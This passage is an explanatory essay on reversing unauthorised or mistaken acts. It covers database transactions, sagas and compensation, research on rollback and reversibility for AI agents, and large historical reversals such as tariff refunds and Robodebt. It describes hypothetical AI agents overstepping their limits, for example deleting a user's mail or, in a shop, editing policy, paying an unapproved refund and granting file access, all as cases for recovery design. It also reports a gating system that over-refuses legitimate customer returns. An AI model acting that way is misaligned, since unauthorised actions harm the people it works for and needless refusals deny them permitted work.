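The database also hides a transaction's changes from everyone else until the transaction commits, so nobody can rely on a change that later disappears. Suppose a second transaction could see the $100 arrive and spend it before the first transaction aborted. The database would then have to undo the second transaction too, which might already have committed.

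### Actions that no database can take back

Gray pointed out that following the string back out of the Labyrinth did not revive the Minotaur Theseus had killed there. He called such acts "real" actions, and his examples included operating a cash dispenser or an airplane's wings. In an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, he gave the simpler example of handing someone a dollar bill. He can ask for it back, but that is another action, and the other person may refuse.

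One way to deal with real actions is to postpone them. A cash machine can record that a customer is due $100 and pay out only when the transaction commits. Emily's agent could likewise have kept a list of proposed deletions from her mailbox and carried them out only when she agreed.

The other way is to run a compensating transaction afterwards. If a company underpays an employee, it makes a second payment for the difference. Gray took the idea from accountants, who correct an error in the books by adding a new entry rather than altering the old one.

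Postponement doesn't work when the result of one action determines the next. Gray's example was a travel agent who arranges flights, a car and a hotel for a customer. Each airline or hotel treats its booking as final, so if the customer cancels the trip, the travel agent has to cancel with each company. Gray proposed that the software record how to cancel each booking at the time it makes the booking. If nothing else worked, the software could send a human the message "Help, I can't handle this".

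*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) turned this approach into a general method. A long transaction holds on to the data it is using and keeps shorter ones waiting, so the paper proposed dividing it into a series of short transactions, called a saga. Each one commits separately, and the system guarantees that either all of them finish or compensating transactions run to amend what the saga has done so far. The drawback is that other people can see and act on the early steps before the saga is complete.

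In The Register's *Deconstructing databases with Jim Gray* (2006), Gray said that 25 years of attempts to build transactions out of smaller transactions had brought "not much success". He had concluded, as accountants had, that nobody can really undo a finished transaction, and that the best remedy is a new one that reverses its effects as far as possible.

### How far the comparison with void acts goes

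Gray derived the concept of a transaction from contract law. He wrote that a contract can be annulled only if it was illegal from the start, and that people correct other bad contracts through further transactions, including legal redress. He did not discuss acts beyond an actor's powers, but his distinction extends to them fairly naturally. An aborted transaction resembles an act that was void from the beginning, since afterwards the accounts look as if nothing had happened. Compensation resembles the later annulment of a voidable act, because the act had real effects for a time and someone had to take a further step to end them.

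Aborting a database transaction differs most from declaring a legal act void in its timing. A database aborts a transaction before any outsider can rely on it, whereas a court may declare an act void years later. The Shelby County bondholder lost money because investors could buy the bonds before anyone had settled whether the board that issued them lawfully existed.

The causes also differ. A transaction might abort because the computer crashed or the account was short of funds, but an unauthorised payment that breaks none of the database's rules will commit like any other.

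Compensation can follow void acts as well as voidable ones. The Pullman lease was void, yet Pullman had to pay for the sleeping cars because it could no longer return them. In Gray's terms, that payment was a compensating transaction. A court can also cancel a voidable contract from the day the parties made it, whereas a refund always leaves both the original payment and the refund on the bank statement.

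Compensation also raises a question of authority that an abort does not, because cancelling a hotel room is another act on the principal's behalf. An agent that booked the room without authority does not gain authority to cancel it by making that mistake, particularly if the hotel charges a fee. The principal might prefer to keep the room.

### Robust Agent Compensation, step by step

Researchers have paid little attention to recovery in AI agents. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works relevant to agents that keep information, permissions or commitments from one task to the next. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, but only 27 offered any way to roll back what an agent had done with it. None reported how often recovery succeeded after something had corrupted the agent's records, or what resources it took. Ding and colleagues searched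 especially hard for work on rollback, so the true share may be lower. But the review was about stored information, so the count does not show how many of the tools agents use have an undo function.

Rollback is also hard to build. Tallam's design includes six possible responses to a tool call, and Tallam considers rollback the most demanding. The software must save the agent's state at regular points, and each tool must offer a way to reverse its effects.

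Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, apply the saga method to AI agents. In their example, an agent has to book a flight, a hotel and a car for a trip. It books the flight and the hotel, but the car booking fails. RAC then proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It has recorded every call in a log, first as pending and then, once the call succeeded, as completed. The log includes each result, such as the flight's confirmation number.
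2. The car company's tool returns an error, and RAC marks that call as failed.
3. If the error looks temporary, RAC waits and tries again. If that doesn't work, it asks a language model to find another tool for the job, perhaps one from a different car company.
4. If every attempt fails, RAC uses the log to work out which calls depended on which, and reverses the order. The hotel comes first, then the flight.
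5. For each call, it finds the tool that cancels it, fills in the confirmation number from the log and runs it.
6. It gives the agent a report of what happened, so that the agent can decide what to do next. If a cancellation fails, RAC stops and reports the error to the user.

Ordinary code keeps the log and works out the order in which to undo actions, so recovery doesn't depend on the agent's memory of what it did. But RAC needs information about which tool reverses which. A developer can list the pairs, or a tool's description can name its inverse. Otherwise RAC uses a language model to identify the pairs, as it did in most of the tests.

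If RAC can't find an inverse for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues explain that raising an error instead would disrupt normal work. For example, an agent that printed a line of text would trigger an error because no "unprint" tool exists. They call their approach a simplification and suggest that future versions could ask the user or a model.

This default is dangerous for out-of-scope acts. A tool for sending email may have no inverse because nobody can recall the message. RAC would then treat the email as harmless and could report a complete rollback even though the message was still in the recipient's inbox.

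Retrying also has risks. If a payment goes through but the confirmation is lost, a second attempt may pay twice. Gray's remedy for the equivalent problem in databases was to number each real action so that the system could recognise and discard duplicates.

RAC would not have helped Emily, because it responds to errors, and her agent's deletions succeeded. A developer can prompt a model to watch for other kinds of failure, which might include a lack of authority, but that model would make the same mistakes as other detectors of out-of-scope acts. RAC also rolls back everything, so if an agent answered thirty customers properly and gave one unauthorised refund, RAC would try to undo all of it.

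*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) proposes a narrower method for users who change their minds while an agent is working. The software finds the earliest action that has lasting effects and conflicts with the new instruction, keeps everything before it and reverses what came after. In 1,008 test runs, the results were about as good as those from starting again, which threw away 14.6 times as many completed steps. The method still reverses authorised work done after the conflicting action, so it only partly solves the problem of the thirty customers.

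Zhai and colleagues also distinguish an agent's own memory from the outside world. Software can always delete the last part of an agent's conversation, but this doesn't undo the emails the agent sent during that part. It can make things worse, because the agent may forget that it sent an email and send it again. RAC's report to the agent guards against such repeats.

Perera and colleagues tested RAC on one problem that required the agent to undo its earlier actions. The agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the other two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of three with GPT-5.4, a stronger model. SagaLLM, an earlier system based on sagas, succeeded once with the weaker model and never with the stronger one. An ordinary agent failed every time with both models, even with instructions on how to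 recover. Three runs are far too few to rank the models, but using a stronger model clearly did not solve the problem.

### Looking for an inverse before the call

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, look for the inverse before the agent acts. An expert first writes down, for every tool that changes something, what could reverse it. When the agent proposes a call, POLAR searches these notes and the current records for a sequence of tools that would undo it, and scores each step between 0 and 1:

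- An exact inverse scores w, the expert's confidence in it.
- An inverse that works only under some condition scores w if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.
- A step that compensates at a loss, such as a cancellation with a fee, scores w × (1 − loss).
- A call that uses something up for good, or has effects outside the system, scores 0.

A sequence's score is the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. Suppose the expert is 0.95 confident that cancelling reverses a booking and sets the loss at 0.10. The score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855, so POLAR allows the booking. With a loss of 0.20, the score would be 0.76 and POLAR would block it.

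When a call has no known inverse, POLAR therefore blocks it, while RAC lets it run and treats it as harmless. POLAR's approach is safer but stops more legitimate work.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. It raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on the airline tasks, but five of the six models did worse on the shop tasks. There, POLAR most often refused calls for returns and exchanges, which customers are usually entitled to ask for.

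Even the airline gains may have little to do with inverses. In one variant, the researchers left POLAR with no usable inverse for the airline's tools, so it refused nearly every change. The score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of experiments. The weaker models may have benefited from doing less. POLAR also never ran the inverses it found, so the tests do not show that they would have worked.

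Kang and colleagues state that the score does not measure authorisation. A customer's return can be authorised but hard to reverse. Emily's agent, on the other hand, could have moved her mail to the trash without permission. A check for authority would have blocked that, but a check for reversibility would have allowed it because she could have moved all the mail back.

### Five classes of reversibility

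*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes, each with a default rule for how freely an agent may act.

| Class | What recovery takes | Default rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside | Act |
| R1, restorable | The principal can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
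| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access rights | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect, as with a disclosure | Never act alone |

Exact restoration, R1, has three conditions: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the principal can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of the agent's actions may help with the first condition but not with the other two. The third condition resembles the courts' concern for people who relied on an invalid act.

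Researchers disagree about how to classify a sent email. Zhai and colleagues class it as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put deliberate delivery to an outsider in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. The content probably matters more than the tool. A correction works well if the email gave the wrong meeting time, but it is useless if the agent sent a list of salaries to a customer.

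Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol. They put 333 in R0, the class for tools that have no effect, and 115 in R4, the least reversible class. R4 contains 21% of all the tools but 57% of the 203 that have any effect. Waghmare and Sufi classified each tool by the broadest use it allows, so the figures do not mean that 57% of an agent's changes are irreversible. A tool that can run any database command belongs in R4 even if an agent only uses it to correct addresses.

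The classifications are also drafts. Sufi reviewed 150 of them with the help of an AI system, which proposed most of the ratings for him to approve in batches. Of the 148 ratings he gave, 75 (50.7%) matched the original, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. Sufi is a co-author and saw the AI's suggestions, so the match rate does not measure accuracy or agreement between independent judges.

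The original list classed 31 of the 150 tools as exactly restorable (R1) and 34 as irreversible (R4), while the reviewer put two in R1 and 65 in R4. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen the change and who would have to carry out the recovery. A tool's name rarely shows either, so a company would have to classify its tools by how it uses them.

Such classes could let an agent make reversible changes freely, but they did not reduce the number of approvals needed when Waghmare and Sufi compared their main system with a simple rule based on whether a call reads or writes. On recordings of 1,209 ordinary agent runs, the main system would have required 1,904 approvals and the simple rule 1,895. The main system was better at detecting attacks, because it also treated some web requests as possible leaks once the agent had read data.

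### What a tool's description can reveal

An agent or a policy check often has only the tool's own description to go on. In a post on these descriptions, the Model Context Protocol (2026) explains four hints that the author of a tool can attach:

- whether the tool only reads (if the author leaves this out, the client assumes that it may also write)
- whether it can destroy something (assumed yes)
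- whether repeating the same call has no further effect (assumed no)
- whether it deals with an open world of outside systems, such as the web (assumed yes)

The third hint matters for retries, because a payment tool that ignores duplicate requests is safe to call twice. None of the four hints specifies an inverse operation, or a fee or deadline for reversing the call. Perera and colleagues propose adding a field that identifies the tool for cancelling a given tool's action, such as "cancel_flight" for "book_flight".

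The protocol's defaults are cautious, but the hints are only as reliable as the people who write them. According to *Class ToolAnnotations*, in the Model Context Protocol's documentation, a client should never decide how to use a tool based on hints from an untrusted server. A field naming a tool's inverse would have the same weakness, since a careless or dishonest author could name a tool that reverses nothing.

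Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints for 481 tools into their own classes and compared the results with their list. The two differed for 118 tools. The hints gave the stricter class for 85 of these and the more lenient one for 33. Ten tools whose hints marked them as read-only were in R4 on the list. Some of the differences may be mistakes in the list, but others were unavoidable because no combination of the four hints corresponds to "compensable at a known cost".

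### Undoing that destroys other people's work

Restoring an old value can erase changes made since. Suppose an agent wrongly credits $50 to a customer's balance of $100, and the customer then deposits $30, bringing the balance to $180. If the bank restores the balance logged before the agent's credit, the customer has $100 and loses the deposit. If it subtracts $50 instead, the balance is $130, which is correct. Gray noted in 1981 that additions and subtractions can be undone in any order like this, and that nobody knew how far the method would generalise.

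Waghmare and Sufi tested the same problem on files. An agent edited a file, a colleague then edited another paragraph, and the researchers tried three ways of reversing the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the colleague's work every time. The second method restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, so it left both edits in place. The third method compared the versions and removed only the agent's change, which worked every time. When both edits were on the same line instead, the third method stopped and left the decision to a person.

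A database table gave a similar result. The agent created a table, a colleague added a row, and deleting the table also deleted the row. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a test that only compared the two states would have reported a perfect recovery.

In Git, a system programmers use to track versions of their code, the usual undo step removes the latest saved change. When a colleague had saved a change after the agent, that step removed the colleague's change from the project's current history and kept the agent's, although the colleague's file remained on disk. A simple check of which change was latest prevented this mistake.

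Even for closing a browser tab, whether the action can be undone depends on the browser and the page. Reopening the tab recovered text from a plain form in Chromium and Firefox, but in Safari it did so only if the page itself had saved the text. All three browsers lost unsaved writing in a more elaborate text editor.

These experiments show that a recovery needs two checks, one that the agent's change is gone and one that everyone else's later work is still there. They don't show how often an undo goes wrong, because they were small and the researchers chose the cases to test particular claims about recovery.

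### Recovering from five calls

Suppose a shop manager asks an agent to draft a reply to a customer whose lamp arrived broken. The agent makes five calls that nobody authorised:

1. It edits the shop's shared returns policy.
2. It emails the customer and promises an $80 refund.
3. It pays the refund.
4. It deletes the complaint from the shop's database.
5. It gives a freelance repairer access to the folder of customer orders.

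The manager finds out three hours later. The shop keeps old versions of its files and backs up its database every night.

| Call | Best available recovery | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Edited file | Remove the agent's edit and keep later ones | Decisions that staff made under the altered policy |
| Email | Send a correction | A written promise that the customer may rely on |
| Refund | Ask the customer to return $80 | An $80 loss if she refuses |
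| Deleted record | Restore it from last night's backup | The loss of any notes that staff added this morning |
| Changed access | Withdraw the repairer's access | Any copies of the orders that the repairer made |

By Waghmare and Sufi's definitions, the edit to the file is probably R1 if no customer saw the altered policy. The email is R4. The refund fits R3 better than R2 because it depends on someone outside the shop. The deleted record is R3 if a technician has to restore it, and would be R4 without the backup. The change of access is R3.

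RAC would not have reacted to any of these calls, because none produced an error. If the manager had triggered a rollback by hand, it would have undone the calls in strict reverse order. The shop would then have withdrawn the repairer's access first, as it should, but it would also have asked the customer for $80 back before explaining that the promise was a mistake. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for software designers, notes that the steps need not follow the exact reverse order and that some can run at the same time.

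A court could declare all five acts void. That ruling might release the shop from the promise and entitle it to the $80, but would not change anything else in the table's last column.

The manager also needs to know what has not been put right. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) built TaskVM, a system that labels an agent's actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. Before a rollback, it shows the user which steps it can restore and which effects it can't automatically undo or compensate for. In tests that called for restoring an earlier state, it succeeded in four of six trials. Two other agents, which had no restore command, failed in all eight of theirs. An accurate list of the remaining effects is useful even when recovery fails, because the manager can then warn the customers whose orders the repairer saw.

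### Why long tasks are hard to reverse

Five calls are few for a modern agent. If each call has probability p of being reversible, and the calls are independent, the probability that all n of them are reversible is pⁿ. For 20 calls at 0.95 each:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Although each call is very likely to be reversible, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 is not. For a 90% chance of reversing them all, each call would need about a 99.5% chance of being reversible.

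Real calls are not independent. If an agent edits 20 files in one folder and a single backup covers them all, the shop can probably restore all of them or none, and the chance of restoring all of them stays close to 0.95. Calls that only read usually need no reversal, which also improves the odds. If only eight of the 20 calls change anything, the chance of reversing them all is about 0.66, even if those eight are independent. But a mixed job such as the one for the broken lamp uses several systems that can fail separately, so it is closer to the independent case.

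POLAR's scoring rule would not show this accumulation, because it scores a sequence by its weakest step. A sequence of 20 steps that each score 0.95 still scores 0.95, though these scores are not probabilities.

Zhai and colleagues argue that a more capable model cannot remove the problem of irreversible actions, because no amount of planning will unsend an email or reverse a settled payment. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but it would be no more able to undo them than a worse one. They recommend changing the tools instead, by adding ways to cancel an action or by moving irreversible steps to the end of the job.

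The second suggestion is Gray's postponement again. If the shop's software had held outgoing emails and payments until the manager read the draft reply, she could have discarded the promise and the refund before the customer knew about either.

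## What it took to undo unauthorised acts on a large scale

The shop manager had five calls to put right, whereas in March 2026 a US court told customs officials to correct records covering some 53 million import entries, because each included a tariff that the president had no power to impose. Their progress is easier to judge when compared with three other large reversals: English councils' void contracts with banks, unlawful welfare debts in Australia, and mistaken trades on US stock exchanges. None involved a language model, but ordinary software generated the Australian debts and made some of the trades.

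### The US tariffs

From February 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president "regulate" imports in a national emergency. The rates included at least 10% on imports from all trading partners, with some exemptions, and for a time 145% on most Chinese goods. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their own rulings, so importers had to keep paying until the Supreme Court decided that the tariffs had no legal basis (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

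On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and the Act's long list of presidential powers does not mention tariffs or duties. Collection ended four days later, according to the law firm O'Melveny (2026). By then the government had collected about $166 billion.

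Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting, thought the president had merely "checked the wrong statutory box", because other statutes might justify most of the tariffs after a few more procedural steps. Delaware's test in Moelis would make such an act voidable, because there was a lawful way to do it. Federal courts don't apply that test to taxes, and Kavanaugh's premise has since weakened. He listed Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 among those statutes, and Trump then used it to impose a temporary 10% tariff. James (2026), in *Trump's Tariffs face $31 billion refund lawsuit. Will Americans benefit?*, reports that a trade court ruled that tariff unlawful too. On December 2 importers sued to preserve their claims to more than $31 billion collected under it.

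The Supreme Court's opinion does not mention refunds (Freeman Law, *IEEPA Tariff Refunds*, 2026), and that question went to Judge Richard Eaton of the US Court of International Trade. When goods arrive, importers file a record called an entry, which US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) later "liquidates" by fixing the final duty. On March 4 Eaton ordered CBP to liquidate the affected entries without the unlawful tariffs. He held that every importer of record, the business legally responsible for the duty, was entitled to benefit, according to Cleary Gottlieb (2026). CBP had to treat the tariffs as void from the beginning in its accounts, recalculating each bill without them and returning the difference with interest.

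CBP replied that it could not comply and warned that its procedures and technology were "not well suited to a task of this scale" (Bloomberg Government's *US Tells Tariff Refund Judge It Can't Comply With Order*). Importers often combined several tariffs on one line of an entry, so staff might have to separate the unlawful part by hand. Even after that, each refund would take about five minutes. CBP calculated that 53,173,939 entries would take 4,431,161 hours (Green Worldwide's *CBP Declaration Outlines Operational Hurdles in Processing IEEPA Tariff Refunds*), or about 2,200 people working full time for a year.

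Eaton suspended his order within two days so that CBP could build software to process the refunds (Whitlatch and Kirchner, *IEEPA Tariff Updates Since the February Supreme Court Ruling*, 2026). The new system opened in April, and the first payments went out around May 11 (Xinhua, *Trump administration hands back 100 billion USD in tariff refunds*, 2026). Completed refunds, including interest, reached $20.6 billion by May 22 (CBP, 2026) and $71.06 billion by June 29 (Lord, 2026, a declaration by a CBP official). By the end of July, they reached about $100 billion (ABC News, *Trump administration pays out milestone $100 billion in tariff refunds*, 2026).

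That was fast, given that the government had said in March it could not do it. CBP already had a record of every payment, and most of the work was arithmetic that software could repeat.

The remaining refunds were harder for legal reasons. An entry normally becomes final 180 days after liquidation, and CBP maintained that it could not reopen a final entry without a court's permission. By late June its system had rejected 4.36 million entries, some because they were too old to reopen and others because the importer had already claimed refunds on them. Eaton gave that permission in two July orders, which were expected to help importers in about 3,700 pending lawsuits, according to Morgan Lewis' *Reliquidation and Relief* (2026).

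CBP then delayed the next phase in August so that the refunds wouldn't disturb other duties that importers had properly paid (Law360's *Next Phase of IEEPA Refund System 'Temporarily Delayed'*). A bank that restores an old balance can similarly wipe out a later deposit. Once the phase started, CBP cleared nearly 16 million more entries in just over two weeks, according to Law360's *CBP Clears Nearly 16M Imports In 3rd Tariff Refund Phase*. Missing bank details also held up refunds. In July the U.S. Court of International Trade (2026) noted that 9,837 were waiting because the importers had not supplied them.

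The latest total is less precise because it covers refunds of every kind of customs duty. Baranovsky (2026), in *Charted*, uses Treasury data to put it at $134 billion from May to September. Refunds were only $7.5 billion in the whole of the previous fiscal year, so most of the $134 billion must be refunds of the unlawful tariffs.

The government now argues that only importers that sued should get their money back. The main challenge to that position, described in *American importers are one step closer to receiving $166 billion* (Rogelberg, 2026), is a class action that the trade court allowed to proceed on October 8. In November, the class's lawyers asked for automatic refunds for more than 330,000 importers, and the government has until December 9 to respond. The government has also told an appeal court that Supreme Court precedent bars universal refunds, according to Law360's *CIT Can't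 Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ*. Eaton considers the CASA ruling on universal injunctions irrelevant to his court because Congress gave the trade court exclusive power over these cases.

An importer that waits for the result could miss the two-year deadline to sue. Many trade lawyers think the two years start when the importer deposits the duty, so the earliest claims might expire in February 2027, but no court has yet decided when the period starts. The tariffs were unlawful for every importer, but one that misses the deadline may be unable to recover what it paid.

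### Why a refund can go to the wrong person

CBP can refund only the importer of record, as CBS News' *How consumers can get a refund for Trump tariffs* (2026) explains, and the importer may have passed much of the cost on. Suppose an importer pays $10 in duty on a lamp and charges a shop $6 more for it, and the shop charges its customer $4 more. The importer has lost $4, the shop $2 and the customer $4. A $10 refund leaves the importer $6 ahead, and the shop and the customer get nothing back unless the importer shares it.

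Kyle Pomerleau, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, predicted this kind of windfall in NOTUS's *The Supreme Court's Tariffs Decision Puts the U.S. in Unchartered Economic Territory*. The size of the windfall is uncertain. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that about 26% of the 2025 tariff increase reached consumer prices, but its study covered the tariffs in general and did not track who kept the refunds. The Tax Foundation estimated that the unlawful tariffs cost a typical household $700 in 2025.

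Some companies have volunteered to share the money. Amazon, which received $600 million, said it had absorbed most of the cost and would refund customers in the "limited" cases where they had paid more. Walmart suggested it would lower prices, which helps future shoppers but not necessarily those who bought during the tariffs. Apple's chief executive had promised to reinvest its $2.2 billion in the United States.

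Customers have also sued retailers. Home Depot opposes combining all the proposed class actions, arguing that they differ too much economically (Law360's *Home Depot, Others Fight Bid To Merge Tariff Refund Suits*). The argument obviously serves its interests, but the difficulty is real, because CBP's records show what an importer paid at the border and nobody has a comparable record of how much of a lamp's retail price was tariff.

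The importer itself can also remain worse off after a full refund. Beth Benike, who runs a small company called Busy Baby, told ABC News that "a refund isn't the same as being made whole." She received $50,000 after months of delays, but during the tariffs she had cut staff and spent her retirement savings to keep the business going.

### Swaps that English councils had no power to make

In the 1980s many British councils made interest-rate swaps with banks. In a swap, the two sides choose a notional sum, which neither lends to the other, and exchange interest payments on it. If a bank pays a fixed 7.5% on £25 million and a council pays the market rate, the council loses £625,000 a year when the market rate is 10% and gains the same amount when it is 5%.

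By March 1989, the London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham had made nearly 600 swaps on notional sums totalling about £6 billion. Its debts were about £390 million, so most of the swaps were bets on interest rates. The bets went badly because the Bank of England's main rate doubled from 7.5% to 15% between May 1988 and October 1989.

Anthony Hazell, the council's auditor, challenged the swaps in court. In Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham, in January 1991, the House of Lords held that Parliament had given councils no power to make swaps, even to manage the risk on their own borrowing, so all of them were void. More than 130 councils had taken part, and the banks' losses are commonly estimated at £600 million or more. As with the Pullman lease, the party released from the deal had been losing money on it.

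The ruling left open what should happen to payments the parties had already made, and settling that took years of further litigation. The best-known case was Westdeutsche Landesbank v Islington. In June 1987 the German bank had paid Islington, another London borough, £2.5 million at the start of a ten-year swap. Islington paid back £1,354,474 in instalments before it stopped in 1989. Since the swap was void, the courts disregarded its terms and compared the payments in each direction. Islington had received £1,145,526 more than it had paid, and owed the bank the difference.

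By the time the case reached the House of Lords in 1996, the only dispute was about interest. The judges held by three to two that the bank could have simple but not compound interest. The gap between the two grows the longer repayment takes. At 8% a year for nine years, for example, simple interest adds 72% to a debt and compound interest adds almost 100%.

The usual six-year time limit threatened the banks' older claims. In Kleinwort Benson v Lincoln City Council (1998), the House of Lords held that a claimant can recover money paid because of a mistake about the law. For such claims, the six years run from when the claimant discovered the mistake or could reasonably have discovered it. Kleinwort Benson could therefore pursue payments made more than six years before it sued, even under void swaps that had run their full course and that both sides thought were finished.

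Undoing the councils' swaps could not reopen the deals the banks had made with other people. A bank that swapped with a council usually made an opposite swap with someone else, so that gains on one would cover losses on the other. When the council's swap turned out to be void, the other remained binding. In South Tyneside v Svenska International, the court refused to let a bank deduct its losses on the opposite swaps from what it had to repay a council.

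Birmingham City Council argued that it owed Kleinwort Benson less because the bank had passed its losses on through other swaps, but the Court of Appeal rejected this in 1996. English courts counted only the payments between the two parties. Tariff refunds work in much the same way. The reason is practical, since a court can add up two sets of payments but could spend years tracing their effects through a market. The drawback is that some people keep money they had already recovered elsewhere, and others bear losses that the invalid deal caused.

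### Robodebt

Australia's welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. From 2015 the government used software to look for people it had overpaid, in a scheme known as Robodebt. The software took a person's annual income from tax records and, where it lacked better information, spread that income evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The software would calculate her income as A$1,000 in every fortnight. The government would then treat her as having hidden income while on benefits and demand money from her unless she could prove otherwise.

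The law did not allow the government to establish a debt from an average. Government lawyers warned about this in 2014. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, reached the same conclusion in several cases. The government neither appealed nor stopped using the method, so his rulings helped hardly anyone beyond the people whose cases he heard.

Deanna Amato sued after the government seized her tax refund to pay a Robodebt. In November 2019 the government conceded that the debt was invalid and stopped raising debts from income averages alone. In May 2020 it promised to refund everyone who had paid. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class-action settlement in June 2021, he put the total of the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, raised against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It agreed to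 return that money and drop the rest.

This was formally the most complete of the four reversals. The government had records of whom it had charged and who had paid, and it could cancel an unpaid debt by changing an entry in its accounts. But hundreds of thousands of people had paid debts that were never valid. Someone who receives an official demand has little reason to suspect that it is void, and a debt collector will not accept the claim that it is.

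The settlement added A$112 million in compensation, including legal costs. Shared equally, this would have been less than A$300 a person. A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, later exposed how much officials had known about the legal problem. In its 2023 report, the commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The claimants' lawyers reopened the case because of the new evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

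Refunds could not repair some of the harm. The commission heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for Robodebts. Other people had spent years believing that they owed the government money or had cheated it. The second settlement is better understood as an attempt to recognise such harm than to reverse it, which is why it came so long after the refunds.

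### When stock exchanges cancel trades

Stock exchanges can cancel a trade as "clearly erroneous" if its price is far enough from the market price. They do so within hours, usually before the buyer has paid or the seller has delivered the shares. The exchange has in effect postponed the irreversible step, as Gray recommended for cash machines. But someone may already have resold the shares or made another trade to offset the first.

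On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Some shares in large companies sold for a cent, and others for $100,000. That evening the exchanges decided to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% above or below the last price before 2:40. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities.

They chose the 60% figure only after the crash. An investor who sold at 61% below the earlier price got the shares back, but one who sold at 59% below did not. Traders who bought during the collapse, and so helped to stop it, could not know which purchases would stand. A trader who bought at a low price and quickly sold at a higher one might have the purchase cancelled but still be bound by the sale. That risk would give traders a good reason to stay out of the market the next time prices fell.

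In September 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, approved clearer thresholds for cancelling trades. If an event affected more than 20 securities, an exchange would normally cancel only trades at least 30% away from the reference price, usually the last price before the event.

Knight Capital, one of the largest US trading firms, came up against that rule on August 1, 2012. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of its eight servers, and a new instruction activated an old function on that server that kept sending orders. The SEC later found that Knight's system, while processing 212 customer orders, made more than four million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, which nearly destroyed it.

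The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half the trading, but few of those prices moved by 30%. Knight asked the SEC for wider cancellations and did not get them. Knight's counterparties had traded at prices that were often unusual but not absurd, and the published rule entitled them to keep their trades.

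Besides the difference in the size of the price changes, the contrast with 2010 shows that the owner's wishes do not affect whether trades are cancelled. Both the exchanges and Knight knew that a machine had traded against its owner's wishes, but the rule is based on the price, because the other side could see it. If an AI agent bought a million shares without authority at the market price, an exchange would have no reason to cancel the purchase.

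The rules now in force rely more on prevention. During normal hours, most listed shares cannot trade outside a moving band around their recent average price. For large companies' shares the band is usually 5% either way. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. An exchange therefore reviews trades in normal hours mainly when the band did not apply or failed to work. The remaining thresholds are:

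| Reference price or event | Normal hours | Before the opening and after the close |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities affected | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities affected | 30% | 30% |

A trader generally has 30 minutes after the trade to ask for a review. The exchange aims to decide within another 30 minutes, and must normally do so before trading starts the next day. The losing side then has 30 minutes to appeal.

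The price bands can fail too. On June 3, 2024, a fault in them let Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive shares appear to trade at $185.10, when they had been worth about $627,000. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled the trades at the mistaken low prices, but this didn't help the Interactive Brokers customers who had rushed to buy because of the false price. Some of them paid as much as $741,971 a share when trading resumed, and the exchange refused to cancel those purchases. The broker spent about $48 million covering most of its customers' losses.

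### What made reversal possible

The four cases differ widely in how much the injured party got back:

| Case | Records | Who could claim | Time limits | Money as a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US tariffs | An entry for each import, often with several tariffs on one line | Importers, but not the customers who shared the cost | Entries become final after 180 days; two years to sue | Returned the duty with interest, but not lost staff or sales |
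| Council swaps | Every payment between bank and council | The bank or council that had paid more | Six years, often from discovery of the mistake | Returned the difference with simple interest, but not losses on other swaps |
| Robodebt | The government's own list of debts and payments | Everyone who had paid | The government repaid without requiring individual suits | Returned the payments, but could not repair distress or deaths |
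| Erroneous trades | Every trade, timed to a fraction of a second | Either side of the trade, if the price was far enough out | 30 minutes | Rarely needed if the exchange cancels; otherwise the loser bears the loss |

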